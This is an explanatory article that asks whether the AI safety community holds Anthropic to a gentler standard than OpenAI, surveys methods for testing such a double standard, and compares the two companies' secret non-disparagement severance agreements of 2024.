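# Is Anthropic judged more gently than OpenAI? Testing the AI safety community for a double standard

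## The two companies, their critics and the charge of leniency

Anthropic and OpenAI are rival AI companies based in San Francisco. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude, both of which are built on large language models. These are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to write, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. Leaders of both companies have said publicly that AI could one day cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction.

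The safety community is a loose network of researchers, forum writers, advocacy groups and funders whose main concern is that danger. It criticises both companies, but some of its own members say it forgives in Anthropic what it condemns in OpenAI. Others say nearly the opposite. Journalists, lawmakers and engineers choosing an employer take cues from the community, so they would pick up any bias in its judgement.

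### How Anthropic came out of OpenAI

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, founded it as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015 with Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others. It later added a for-profit arm. Dario Amodei was its vice-president of research, and he and his sister Daniela both worked on GPT-3, the model that made OpenAI well known among researchers. In 2021 the siblings and five colleagues from OpenAI founded Anthropic, with Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president.

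In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control so powerful a technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Either way, a comparison unfavourable to OpenAI was part of Anthropic's identity from the beginning. Even the companies' slogans invited it. OpenAI called itself a "research and deployment" company, while Anthropic used the label "safety and research", according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021).

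Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the safety community, as Nolan reported, and many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good, and whose adherents came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. Its early funding had similar origins. Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on AI risk. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of effective altruist causes, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another donor to the movement, led the next round, by which time Anthropic had around 40 staff. People also kept moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's project on controlling AI systems smarter than people, did so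 in May 2024.

Anthropic still had to explain why people afraid of powerful AI should build it. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It adds that if future models do turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models too. It concludes that an institution that puts safety first needs frontier models, meaning models among the most capable in existence.

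Anthropic admitted that this strategy could backfire, since safety research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It offered some signs of restraint. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and begun offering it to the public only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It also planned to publish commitments to develop models past a certain level of capability only if safety standards could be met.

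People who accept this argument can regard a new Claude model as a drawback worth tolerating for the sake of safety research, and a new ChatGPT model as ordinary commerce. Those who reject it see two companies launching products, and find it strange that anyone reacts to them differently.

Anthropic has grown from a small research group into a company with more than 5,000 employees, and in November 2026 it went public in the largest stock offering on record. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) put its market value at $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. The company still emphasises safety. Dario Amodei spoke at the listing of an "obsession with safety", though NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) also reported critics' doubts that this would last under pressure from shareholders.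 After the listing, he announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's newest model, to improve its security and its alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). He added in the essay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, that he still thought stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Who does the judging

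Much of the safety community's discussion takes place on two public forums. LessWrong grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic thinker about AI, and its users discuss reasoning about as seriously as AI. The Effective Altruism Forum serves the effective altruism movement. People on both sites post essays, argue in the comments and vote one another up or down, often under pseudonyms, and some work at the companies under discussion.

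One exchange on LessWrong shows how widely opinion varies. A user asked others to score AI companies by how each dollar they spend affects the future, with the worst company at −100. One person gave an average company −100 and Anthropic −75, because they thought a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would be slightly less likely to kill everyone if Anthropic controlled it. The same person saw a substantial chance, though below one half, that Anthropic was the worst company of all, because its visible concern for safety might persuade governments that they don't need to regulate. Another user thought Anthropic was already doing more damage than OpenAI by giving people who fear extinction a comfortable reason to join the AI race and keep quiet. Neither thought Anthropic was good for the world, and someone who rates it above OpenAI can still want both companies to stop.

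Watchdogs, the organisations that track or grade AI companies' safety conduct, work more systematically. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit chaired by the physicist Max Tegmark, publishes a report card on the leading companies. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well they manage risk. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman scored the companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch. The Midas Project, Tyler Johnston's small nonprofit, tracks whether companies keep their promises and campaigns against those it thinks have not. A grader who applies one written list of criteria to every company has less room for favouritism than a commenter in a forum thread, though somebody still has to choose and weight the criteria.

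Some individuals also write or speak under their own names. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026, blamed both companies. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks well and are "locked in a race to get there first".

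These groups overlap, and none of them speaks for the rest. The clearest recent example is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Tegmark and Johnston signed it, so the leaders of two of the watchdogs have publicly taken a side. Elmore also signed, as did Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence since before either company existed.

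But Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did novelists, mathematicians and a former prime minister of Nepal. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, remarked that the signatories rarely agree on anything about AI, and Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, said much the same of his own coalition. The list therefore shows that hostility to Anthropic has become broad, but it is a poor measure of what the safety community believes, since many signatories do not belong to that community and many of its members work at Anthropic.

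### Safety frameworks and system cards

The critics spend much of their time on documents that the companies write about themselves, including their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a published policy in which a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous, such as giving real help to somebody who wants to make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for those capabilities and promises certain safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework were both first published in 2023. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Anthropic responded to Coxon's accusations by pointing to its policy as a guide to when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards.

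A system card is a report on a model's tests and risks that a company publishes when it releases the model. It covers what the testers looked for, what the model did, and why the company judged it fit to release.

Companies began publishing both kinds of document voluntarily. A company that loosened its framework or published a thin system card had little to fear apart from criticism, which is one reason it matters whether the critics are even-handed. Counts of criticisms are also hard to compare, because outsiders learn much of what they know about a model from its maker. A company that discloses more faults can therefore attract more complaints than one that has the same faults but discloses fewer.

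### The charge and its opposite

A student made the charge of leniency most plainly, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in early 2025. Anthropic was pushing the technology forward, the student wrote, and openly meant to build AI that matches human abilities in general, so why did it "get a pass"? The student voiced suspicions about funders and people hoping for jobs at the company, but admitted to having little confidence in these suspicions. One reply gave a simpler explanation: many people in the movement think Anthropic is less likely than its rivals to kill everyone. If they have good grounds for that belief, their milder tone reflects the evidence rather than leniency.

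The Center for AI Safety, itself part of the safety community, is the most prominent organisation making the charge today. In its newsletter issue *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, it wrote that Anthropic still enjoys a "halo effect" and has received relatively little criticism from AI safety organisations, which it attributed to close ties and a general assumption that Anthropic is the most responsible developer. The Center is a party to the dispute because it organised the open letter, and its newsletter appeared in the same weeks as a burst of very public criticism. But its claim is about the longer record, and Fortune (2026) had made a similar observation before the letter, when Coxon resigned. Fortune noted that researchers leaving AI companies had issued several public warnings over the years, and that Anthropic had largely avoided them, with most of the criticism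 aimed at OpenAI.

That pattern fits the charge, but it would also appear if Anthropic had simply behaved better, or if fewer unhappy people had left it.

The opposite complaint is that critics are too hard on Anthropic. The blogger awestover writes, "I’ve been historically too critical of Anthropic specifically, and this was a mistake." awestover had criticized Dario Amodei for building AI while putting the chance that it causes something close to human extinction at around 25%, but on reflection was glad that Amodei is open about the number. Someone whose actions don't match their true beliefs may eventually change the actions, but if critics punish the inconsistency, the easiest response is to stop holding the true belief or stop admitting it. An executive who never mentioned the risk would not face this criticism. The blogger now advises people who insist on making AI more capable to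 do it at Anthropic, with Google DeepMind as second choice, because of their safety teams and what the blogger considers a better safety culture.

People often ask Elmore why she attacks Anthropic when there are worse companies, and she begins *Anthropic delenda est* with that question. She accepts that she singles Anthropic out and defends doing so. In her view, every company trying to build superintelligence does the same harm, and Anthropic does further harm by spreading the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it. *The MisAnthropic Statement* makes a similar argument. It says that Anthropic "and its rivals" are racing, but it is directed at Anthropic because, it says, only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and profits from that reputation.

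awestover and Elmore are thus looking at the same fact, that Anthropic talks about the danger more than others do. He counts it in the company's favour and she counts it against. Neither of them is judging Anthropic purely by what it does.

The charge of leniency and its opposite could both be correct, because judgments of Anthropic may vary with the person, the year and the kind of act. A researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic may go easy on it, while a campaigner for a pause goes out of her way to attack it. In September 2026 a reporter wrote that OpenAI still took most of the public criticism, but on the day of Anthropic's listing in November more than 100 protesters stood outside Anthropic's headquarters. Someone persuaded by the argument for frontier research might excuse Anthropic a risky launch that they would hold against OpenAI, but be angrier with Anthropic over a broken promise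 because they had believed it.

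## What a double standard is and how to test for one

A double standard means judging the same act differently because of who did it, when all else relevant to the judgement is equal. Sociologists use a similar idea for judgements of ability. In *On the Application-Files Design for the Study of Competence and Double Standards*, Foschi (2006) describes the requirements people must meet before others accept that they are good at something. If those requirements depend on who the person is, such as their sex or ethnicity, the assessor has a double standard. For example, an employer who requires two good test results from a man but three from a woman has a double standard, even if both are hired.

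Much of this research is about low-status people who have to prove more than others. But sociologists also count liking and disliking among the causes of double standards, and they have described reverse double standards, where the low-status person gets the easier test. They have also studied judgements of moral character, which is closer to what critics of AI companies do. In these terms, the charge against the safety community is that it wants more proof before thinking badly of Anthropic than of OpenAI.

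Because a double standard requires that everything relevant be equal, several things that resemble one don't count. For example, a critic who excuses every AI company's mistakes may be showing undue leniency, meaning a milder judgement than the act and the record warrant, but is applying the same standard to all of them.

A single rule can also give different results for companies with different records. Suppose someone believes a company's explanation unless that company has misled people before. They might accept an explanation from one company and reject the same explanation from another.

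Promises matter too. If Anthropic promised something and OpenAI never did, the same conduct is a broken promise at Anthropic and merely a bad decision at OpenAI. A critic who is angrier with Anthropic in that case is reacting to an extra fact. (The critic still has to hold OpenAI to whatever OpenAI promised.)

Unequal attention is also different from a double standard, which concerns what people conclude once they have looked at a company. OpenAI could receive ten critical articles to Anthropic's two because more reporters were covering it, even if every article applied the same test. A count of complaints mostly measures how often people looked, though being ignored can still benefit a company.

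### How a fair critic can reach unequal verdicts

Suppose companies A and B each delete the same commitment from a safety policy without telling anyone, and that a company acting in bad faith is three times as likely to do this as one acting in good faith. Before the deletions, a critic put the odds that A was acting in bad faith at 1 to 9 (a probability of 10%) and the odds for B at 1 to 1 (50%).

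She applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief from evidence, by multiplying the odds she started with (her prior odds) by the strength of the evidence, which is 3. The odds that A meant badly become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. For B they become 3 to 1, or 75%, so she thinks A probably meant well and B probably didn't. An onlooker sees her reach opposite verdicts on the same act, but she gave the evidence the same weight in both cases.

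Bias could have entered in two places. She might have weighed the evidence unequally, for example by telling herself that A must have had a good reason and multiplying by only 1.5. That would leave A at about 14% instead of 25%. Or her starting odds might have been wrong. If she got the 1 to 9 odds from friends who work at A, and A's record doesn't support them, she judges A too gently even though her arithmetic is correct.

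These errors are easier to tell apart when there are several acts. The table continues the example, on the assumption that each new act is independent of the one before and just as telling.

| Acts so far | A, weighed fairly | B, weighed fairly | A, if she explains every act away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 10% |
| 4 | 90% | 99% | 10% |

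Starting with too much trust does limited damage if the critic counts the evidence honestly, because after four acts her opinions of A and B are nearly the same. If she is still at 10%, she has excused every act. Hardly anyone writes down odds like these, but someone's posts over a few years often show whether bad news about a company ever changed their opinion of it at all.

### The dispute among psychologists

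Political psychologists have been arguing about the same problem, with parties instead of companies. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. In a classic one from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated the methods of invented studies on whether executions deter murder. The methods stayed the same and only the results changed, but people rated the research higher when they liked the result. In another, Democrats and Republicans liked the same welfare policy more when they believed their own party backed it.

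Across all the experiments, the average correlation between how much people liked the implications of something and how well they rated it was 0.245, where 0 means no relation. It was similar for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). Ditto and colleagues call this bias. They define bias as judging otherwise identical information more favourably when it suits one's side, which is close to the definition of a double standard.

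Baron and Jost objected in *False Equivalence* that it may be rational to judge new information by what one already believes. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) made a related objection to the experiments. Switching the party behind a policy changes whether readers want to like it, but it can also change what they expect from the policy, which affects their reasoning too. So people can judge the same text differently without wanting to reach a convenient conclusion. A company's name would raise the same difficulty, since "OpenAI" at the top of a story reminds readers of what they have heard about the company.

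*Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto et al., 2019) replied that prior beliefs may properly influence people's conclusions, but should not influence how strong they judge new evidence to be. Someone who marks down every study that disagrees with them could never find out that they were wrong. In the example above, the critic's opinion of A should affect the 1 to 9 but not the 3. For this reason, the 51 experiments all asked people to rate the information or behaviour in front of them, and Ditto and his co-authors left out experiments that only measured general attitudes afterwards.

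That distinction applies to critics of AI companies, though less neatly than to people rating a study's methods. How much a contract clause restricts a former employee doesn't depend on which company wrote it, but the company's record can be evidence of why it wrote the clause. If a company has already used such clauses to silence people, a vague new one from that company is more worrying, and a fair critic can say so. Different ratings of the same clause's severity are therefore much better evidence of bias than different readings of the motive behind it.

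Several newer experiments try to get around the problem of priors. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand had people estimate the chance that each of 16 political statements was true. They told people that they would see a signal, the word TRUE or FALSE, that would be right two times in three, then showed it and asked for a new estimate. Because people knew how reliable the signal was, the researchers could calculate what each person should believe after seeing it and measure how far the new estimate differed. Nobody can do this calculation for real criticism of AI companies, because the reliability of newspaper stories about them isn't known.

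The same paper describes a 1987 experiment on women who drank a lot of coffee. These women were more critical than other people of research linking coffee to a disease, but they still raised their estimates of their own risk of getting it. A forum user could likewise criticize a report about Anthropic and, without saying so, trust the company less afterward.

Other researchers removed the differences in knowledge. Tyler Hubeny and his colleagues gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. People were more likely to believe claims that flattered their team, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* Because the assignment was random, no group could have known more about Spain on average than another. Apparently, even loyalty formed a few minutes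 earlier can produce the effect by itself.

*Of preferences and priors* used blinding in four studies with 4,010 participants. Some participants rated the quality of a piece of research before they knew whether its results suited their politics, and their ratings served as the impartial benchmark. Among participants who knew the results, preferences and prior beliefs each moved ratings away from that benchmark. This partly supports both sides of the dispute, since prior beliefs explain some of the difference but not all of it.

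Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varied the order in which people got information. The order should make no difference to a rational reader who ends up with the same facts, but someone who knows early on which answer they want may read everything afterwards with that answer in mind. When participants only evaluated ballot propositions, seeing their party's endorsement first had no such effect. The order did matter when they had to argue for or against a proposition. Participants who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to support the proposition if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%.

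This result suggests that bias is more likely in a long comment thread than in a private survey, because people use forums to argue. But this is a guess that extends a finding about ballot propositions to AI companies, and none of these experiments involved Anthropic, OpenAI, or the safety community.

### Comparing real reactions

The most direct test is to compare how critics reacted to a similar act by each company. For example, both companies had secret severance agreements. If critics were much harsher about one company's agreements, and no difference in the agreements or the circumstances explains why, that is evidence of a double standard.

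Researchers who study discrimination in lending do something similar when they compare loan decisions for Black and White applicants with the same credit score, income and savings. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) explains that they usually have to assume their data include everything relevant, though the bank may have known something more. Matched pairs have the same weakness. Two policy changes can look the same on paper even though critics know that one company consulted outsiders first and the other gave them no warning.

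Timing also makes comparison harder, because whichever company acts second is judged by people who already have an opinion about that sort of act. They may be quicker to notice it and angrier that the company didn't learn from its rival, or they may be tired of the subject. Memory is another problem, since someone who is sure that Anthropic gets off lightly will easily remember pairs of cases where it did. It therefore helps to choose the kinds of act to compare before looking at how anyone reacted.

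Comparing what the same critic wrote about both companies also helps, because different people may have commented on each act. If a writer called a contract "outrageous" at OpenAI and the same sort of contract "disappointing" at Anthropic, the difference can't be due to OpenAI having attracted harsher critics. But people change their minds between scandals. The blogger awestover now thinks his earlier criticism of Anthropic was too harsh, so comparing his posts from different years would partly measure his change of mind. Few people write at length about both acts in a pair, and those who do are probably the ones who care most about consistency.

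Even a clear difference in treatment doesn't show whether critics are too soft on Anthropic or too hard on OpenAI. Comparing both with a third company can help, and Google is the obvious choice because it also builds frontier models. If critics treat Google about as harshly as OpenAI for a similar act, Anthropic is the exception, but if they treat Google as mildly as Anthropic, OpenAI is. Google is an imperfect control because it is a much older and larger business that critics have many other reasons to complain about, and it may never have done anything similar enough to compare.

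Critics with no ties to either company can also help test whether ties explain mild judgments of Anthropic. If people with friends, funders or job hopes at Anthropic judge one of its acts mildly, while people without such connections judge the same act severely, that suggests the ties are the cause. If both groups judge it equally mildly, ties are a poor explanation.

People with and without ties also differ in other ways, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Someone with friends at Anthropic may go easy on the company out of loyalty, or because those friends told them something true and reassuring that outsiders don't know. And some people have no ties because they decided long ago that nobody should build frontier AI, so they judge Anthropic harshly mostly because of that decision rather than the particular act.

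### The name-swap test

An experiment could avoid many of these difficulties. In a name-swap test, the researcher describes an act, names Anthropic in half the copies and OpenAI in the other half, and hands out the copies at random. All the readers judge the same act, so there is no dispute about whether two acts were alike, and the two groups of readers should be alike on average. Researchers have long studied racial and sex discrimination this way, by having people assess the same résumé or essay under different names.

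There seems to be no published name-swap experiment on Anthropic and OpenAI, and no systematic count of how the safety forums reacted to comparable acts by the two companies. The experiment wouldn't be expensive. If the bias were as large as the average that Ditto and colleagues found, a study with about 130 respondents would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a smaller bias would take many more respondents.

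The main difficulty, which Tappin and colleagues raised about the political experiments, is that a reader who sees "Anthropic" may judge the act mildly either because they want to or because they think the company's record is good. The results would look the same in either case. The researcher could reduce the problem by asking a narrow question. *Assessing and Blocking Double Standards for Competence* (Foschi, Ndobo and Faure, 2019) found that a specific question about competence often restrained double standards, which were more likely to appear with broader questions, such as whether someone was suitable. For example, the researcher could ask "How much would this clause limit what a former employee can say?" instead of "Is this company trustworthy?", which leaves more room for general feelings about the company.

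It would also be sensible to ask the broad question about trust, since a halo around Anthropic would show up there. A large gap on trust but none on the clause would suggest that people see the act the same way but start with different opinions of the companies. A gap on the clause itself would be much harder to excuse.

A test could also vary the order of information, showing half of the readers the company's name before the description and half after it. Both groups would finish with the same facts, so honest priors should produce the same gap between the companies in each group. If the gap were larger among readers who saw the name first, the name probably affected how they read the description. This test would directly apply Little and Nunnari's method. A researcher could also have people rate the seriousness of the act before seeing any name, which would provide a blinded benchmark.

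It is harder to decide how much detail to include. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) tests a long-standing theory that people use party labels as a shortcut, so the effect of a label should depend on how much else they know about a policy. If the same holds for companies, a two-line description would exaggerate the effect of the name. A two-page description would be more realistic, but people in the safety community follow these companies closely and might recognise the real event behind it.

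Respondents might also guess what the experiment was for, since they already know the question of whether their community favours Anthropic. Anyone who suspects a name-swap test can answer as an even-handed person would. An anonymous survey answer also differs from a post under one's own name that future employers may read, so a survey that found no bias wouldn't rule out bias on the forums.

### The outcome test

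The tests so far compare how harshly critics judge, while the outcome test checks whether their judgements turn out to be right. The economist Gary Becker proposed it because researchers can't see everything a decision-maker sees. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard than White ones, the Black applicants it approves should repay more often than the White applicants it approves. Researchers have since applied the idea to policing (Knowles, Persico and Todd in 2001, among others), lending and scientific publishing, as *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) notes.

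A test for a double standard toward AI companies should check whether critics give one company too much benefit of the doubt. Suppose critics excused ten questionable acts by company A and ten by company B because they thought each company probably had an innocent explanation. If later evidence showed that the explanation was false in six of A's cases and three of B's, critics would appear to have been too ready to believe A.

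The numbers are small. If nine failures were distributed at random among twenty excuses, ten for each company, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would happen about 37% of the time.

Another problem, which economists call infra-marginality, would remain even with more data. The test measures the average excused act, while a double standard is a difference in the point at which a critic stops excusing and starts condemning. For example, a critic might condemn an act only when she is more than 75% sure of bad faith, whichever company is responsible. If every act is either murky, with a 70% chance of bad faith, or mild, with a 20% chance, she excuses them all.

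Now suppose eight of A's ten acts are murky and two are mild, while two of B's are murky and eight are mild. The expected number of failed excuses is 8 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.2 = 6 for A and 2 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.2 = 3 for B. These are the same totals as before, but this time the critic has no double standard, and the totals differ only because more of A's acts were hard to call.

The averages can also hide a real double standard. Suppose the critic excuses A up to 75% but condemns B as soon as she is 40% sure. If A's excused acts are two murky and eight mild, three will fail on average. If B's ten excused acts each carry a 30% chance of bad faith, three will also fail on average. The results match even though she is much stricter with B. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) uses a hiring example to show that the average depends on both the standard and the mix of cases,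 and an outside observer usually can't see the mix.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) introduced a "threshold test" that estimates the borderline and the mix of cases together. The researchers applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the ordinary outcome test can give misleading results in practice. A good search for excuses made for AI companies might find a few dozen, which is far too few to estimate where each critic's borderline lies.

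Someone also has to decide when an excuse has failed. A company that keeps its secrets better will have fewer excuses exposed, so critics will seem to have been right to trust it. Comparing two percentages therefore can't settle the matter, but the outcome test is still worth attempting informally, by going back to particular cases where critics gave a company the benefit of the doubt and checking what happened next.

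### Why votes and sentiment scores are weak evidence

Vote scores on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum are an imperfect way to compare reactions to posts that attack Anthropic and posts that attack OpenAI, because each site's readership changes. If a site's readership doubled between two scandals, a post about the later one could get twice the votes even if the community cared equally about both. Dividing each post's score by the typical score for that month would correct for some of this.

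A post's score depends partly on who wrote it. A well-known writer gets votes for almost anything, so if one wrote about OpenAI and an unknown student wrote about Anthropic, the difference in scores would mostly reflect their reputations. An upvote is also ambiguous, since it may mean "I agree", "this is important", or "more people should argue about this". A post defending Anthropic could get a high score from readers who thought it was wrong and wanted to see the replies. Comments are usually better evidence because people explain in them what they object to.

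Automated sentiment scoring can cover far more text. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025 and used a language model to label posts as positive, neutral or negative about the AI model they mentioned. From late 2023 to late 2025, the positive share for Anthropic rose from roughly 20% to 35%, and the negative share fell from 49% to 27%. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025.

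The reasons people gave were mostly about the products, though the difference in opinion could look like a double standard. Opinion of Anthropic improved most around the release of Claude 4, when its coding tool Claude Code became generally available. Opinion of OpenAI fell sharply when GPT-5 replaced an older model that many users depended on or had grown attached to. Very little of this is about safety. Anger about losing a favourite chatbot and anger about a broken safety promise both count as negative.

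The labels are also imperfect. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared the language model's labels for 150 posts with the majority opinion of three readers, and the model scored 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is good enough for trends in a very large collection. But the researchers caution that Reddit users don't represent users in general, and Reddit users certainly don't represent the safety community, so the study is a reasonable guide only to which products people on Reddit liked.

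### Five questions for each pair

Nobody has run the experiment and the available numbers are poor, so the evidence has to come mainly from close reading of matched pairs. Five questions help keep the comparisons fair.

1. How alike were the acts? It matters what each company did, whether it did so secretly, how many people it affected, and whether it told the truth when somebody asked.
2. How alike were the stakes? Skipping a test on a model that can help with an attack on a power grid is worse than skipping it on a weak one. The same act can become more serious within a year as models improve.
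3. What had each company promised? A broken promise is worse than the same conduct without one. But a critic who relies on this has to look up both companies' promises, including the ones that got less publicity.
4. Who objected, how fast and how strongly? Silence from people who usually comment is more telling than silence from people who never do. Speed only counts from the day outsiders could have known about the act. The strength of a reaction includes what people did, such as resigning or organising a campaign, as well as the adjectives they used.
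5. What did the company change afterwards? If it apologised and fixed the problem within days, critics had less reason to go on complaining, and a short burst of anger may have been all that the act deserved. Where a company changed nothing and the criticism died down anyway, leniency is a more likely explanation.

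## Secret severance agreements at both companies

In mid-2024, outsiders learned that OpenAI and Anthropic had each asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid former employees to criticise the company. At both companies the agreement itself could be secret, so people who had signed couldn't explain their silence. The two stories came out about six weeks apart, and the companies' actions here look more alike than in any other case.

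### OpenAI's agreements

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the safety researcher Jan Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike's first public statement was just "I resigned." On 17 May, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) gave a reason why people who left OpenAI said so little, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She had seen the exit agreement, which forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

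Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. That stake was often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign and believed he was giving up a huge sum.

After the story appeared, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Piper asked whether that was a change of policy, and a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Altman apologised on X. He admitted the exit documents had included a provision about cancelling equity but said he hadn't known about it.

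Piper's second story, which Vox published on 22 May, made this hard to believe. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity. Under those papers, former employees would lose their vested equity if they didn't sign a release within 60 days. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the provision only about a month earlier, but he had signed a letter containing the same threat.

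The leaked documents also showed that OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. In two cases it gave them seven days and resisted requests for more time. When one man hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he couldn't take part in future sales of it. An employment lawyer told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

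On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it released most of them from the ban on criticizing the company, except where the promise had been mutual, and said it would drop the ban from future exit agreements.

Some people on LessWrong doubted that all former staff had been told of their release. On 30 May the user aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which listed more than 500 former staff who might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five had publicly confirmed their release, so aysja asked the others to say whether they had been released too. One former employee replied that OpenAI's email allowed them to criticise the company but not to reveal that the agreement had existed, and that they had written back to ask for permission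 to reveal it.

Piper said in the discussion that she was confident OpenAI had released nearly everyone. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that the exception for mutual agreements mainly covered the people who had left to found Anthropic. If he was right, Anthropic's leaders were still bound not to disparage OpenAI.

### Anthropic's agreements

At the end of June, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong, which he runs, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign similar secret agreements. He said he couldn't share his evidence. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was "similarly bad".

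Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the thread within days, and his answers are collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He said Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. The company had later decided that this practice conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that former employees could now say they had signed, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns.

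McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka asked if this was "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of explicitly forbade people from mentioning them. McCandlish answered that Anthropic wasn't claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement. Habryka asked him to confirm outright that it had, and McCandlish doesn't appear to have replied on the forum.

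By then Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there, had confirmed that he signed one. He later posted the clauses, in which he and Anthropic each promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other and to keep the agreement's existence secret. The ban had exceptions for legally protected whistleblowing and for reporting crimes.

Nanda had received a cash payment and had no equity to lose. Anthropic had also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated other changes for him. When he asked to be released in 2024, the company agreed. He then wrote that he had nothing very disparaging to say, though he worried that Anthropic was making the AI race worse.

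### How alike the two cases were

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing to sign | Equity already earned, or the chance to sell it | A severance payment |
| Secrecy | Signers couldn't reveal the agreement | Same in Nanda's case |
| Who promised not to criticise | Usually only the employee | Both sides in Nanda's case |
| Number of people | Possibly more than 500 | Unknown |
| Legal advice | Resistance to requests for more time | A paid lawyer in Nanda's case |
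| Remedy | Release of most former staff | A safety exception, and release for Nanda when he asked |

OpenAI treated its departing staff much worse. Those who turned down its offer risked losing what they had already earned, while turning down Anthropic's meant only going without a payment they hadn't yet received. But the public was misled in much the same way. If ten people leave a company and none of them complains, outsiders may take that as a good sign, which is a mistake if the company paid or pressured those ten to keep quiet.

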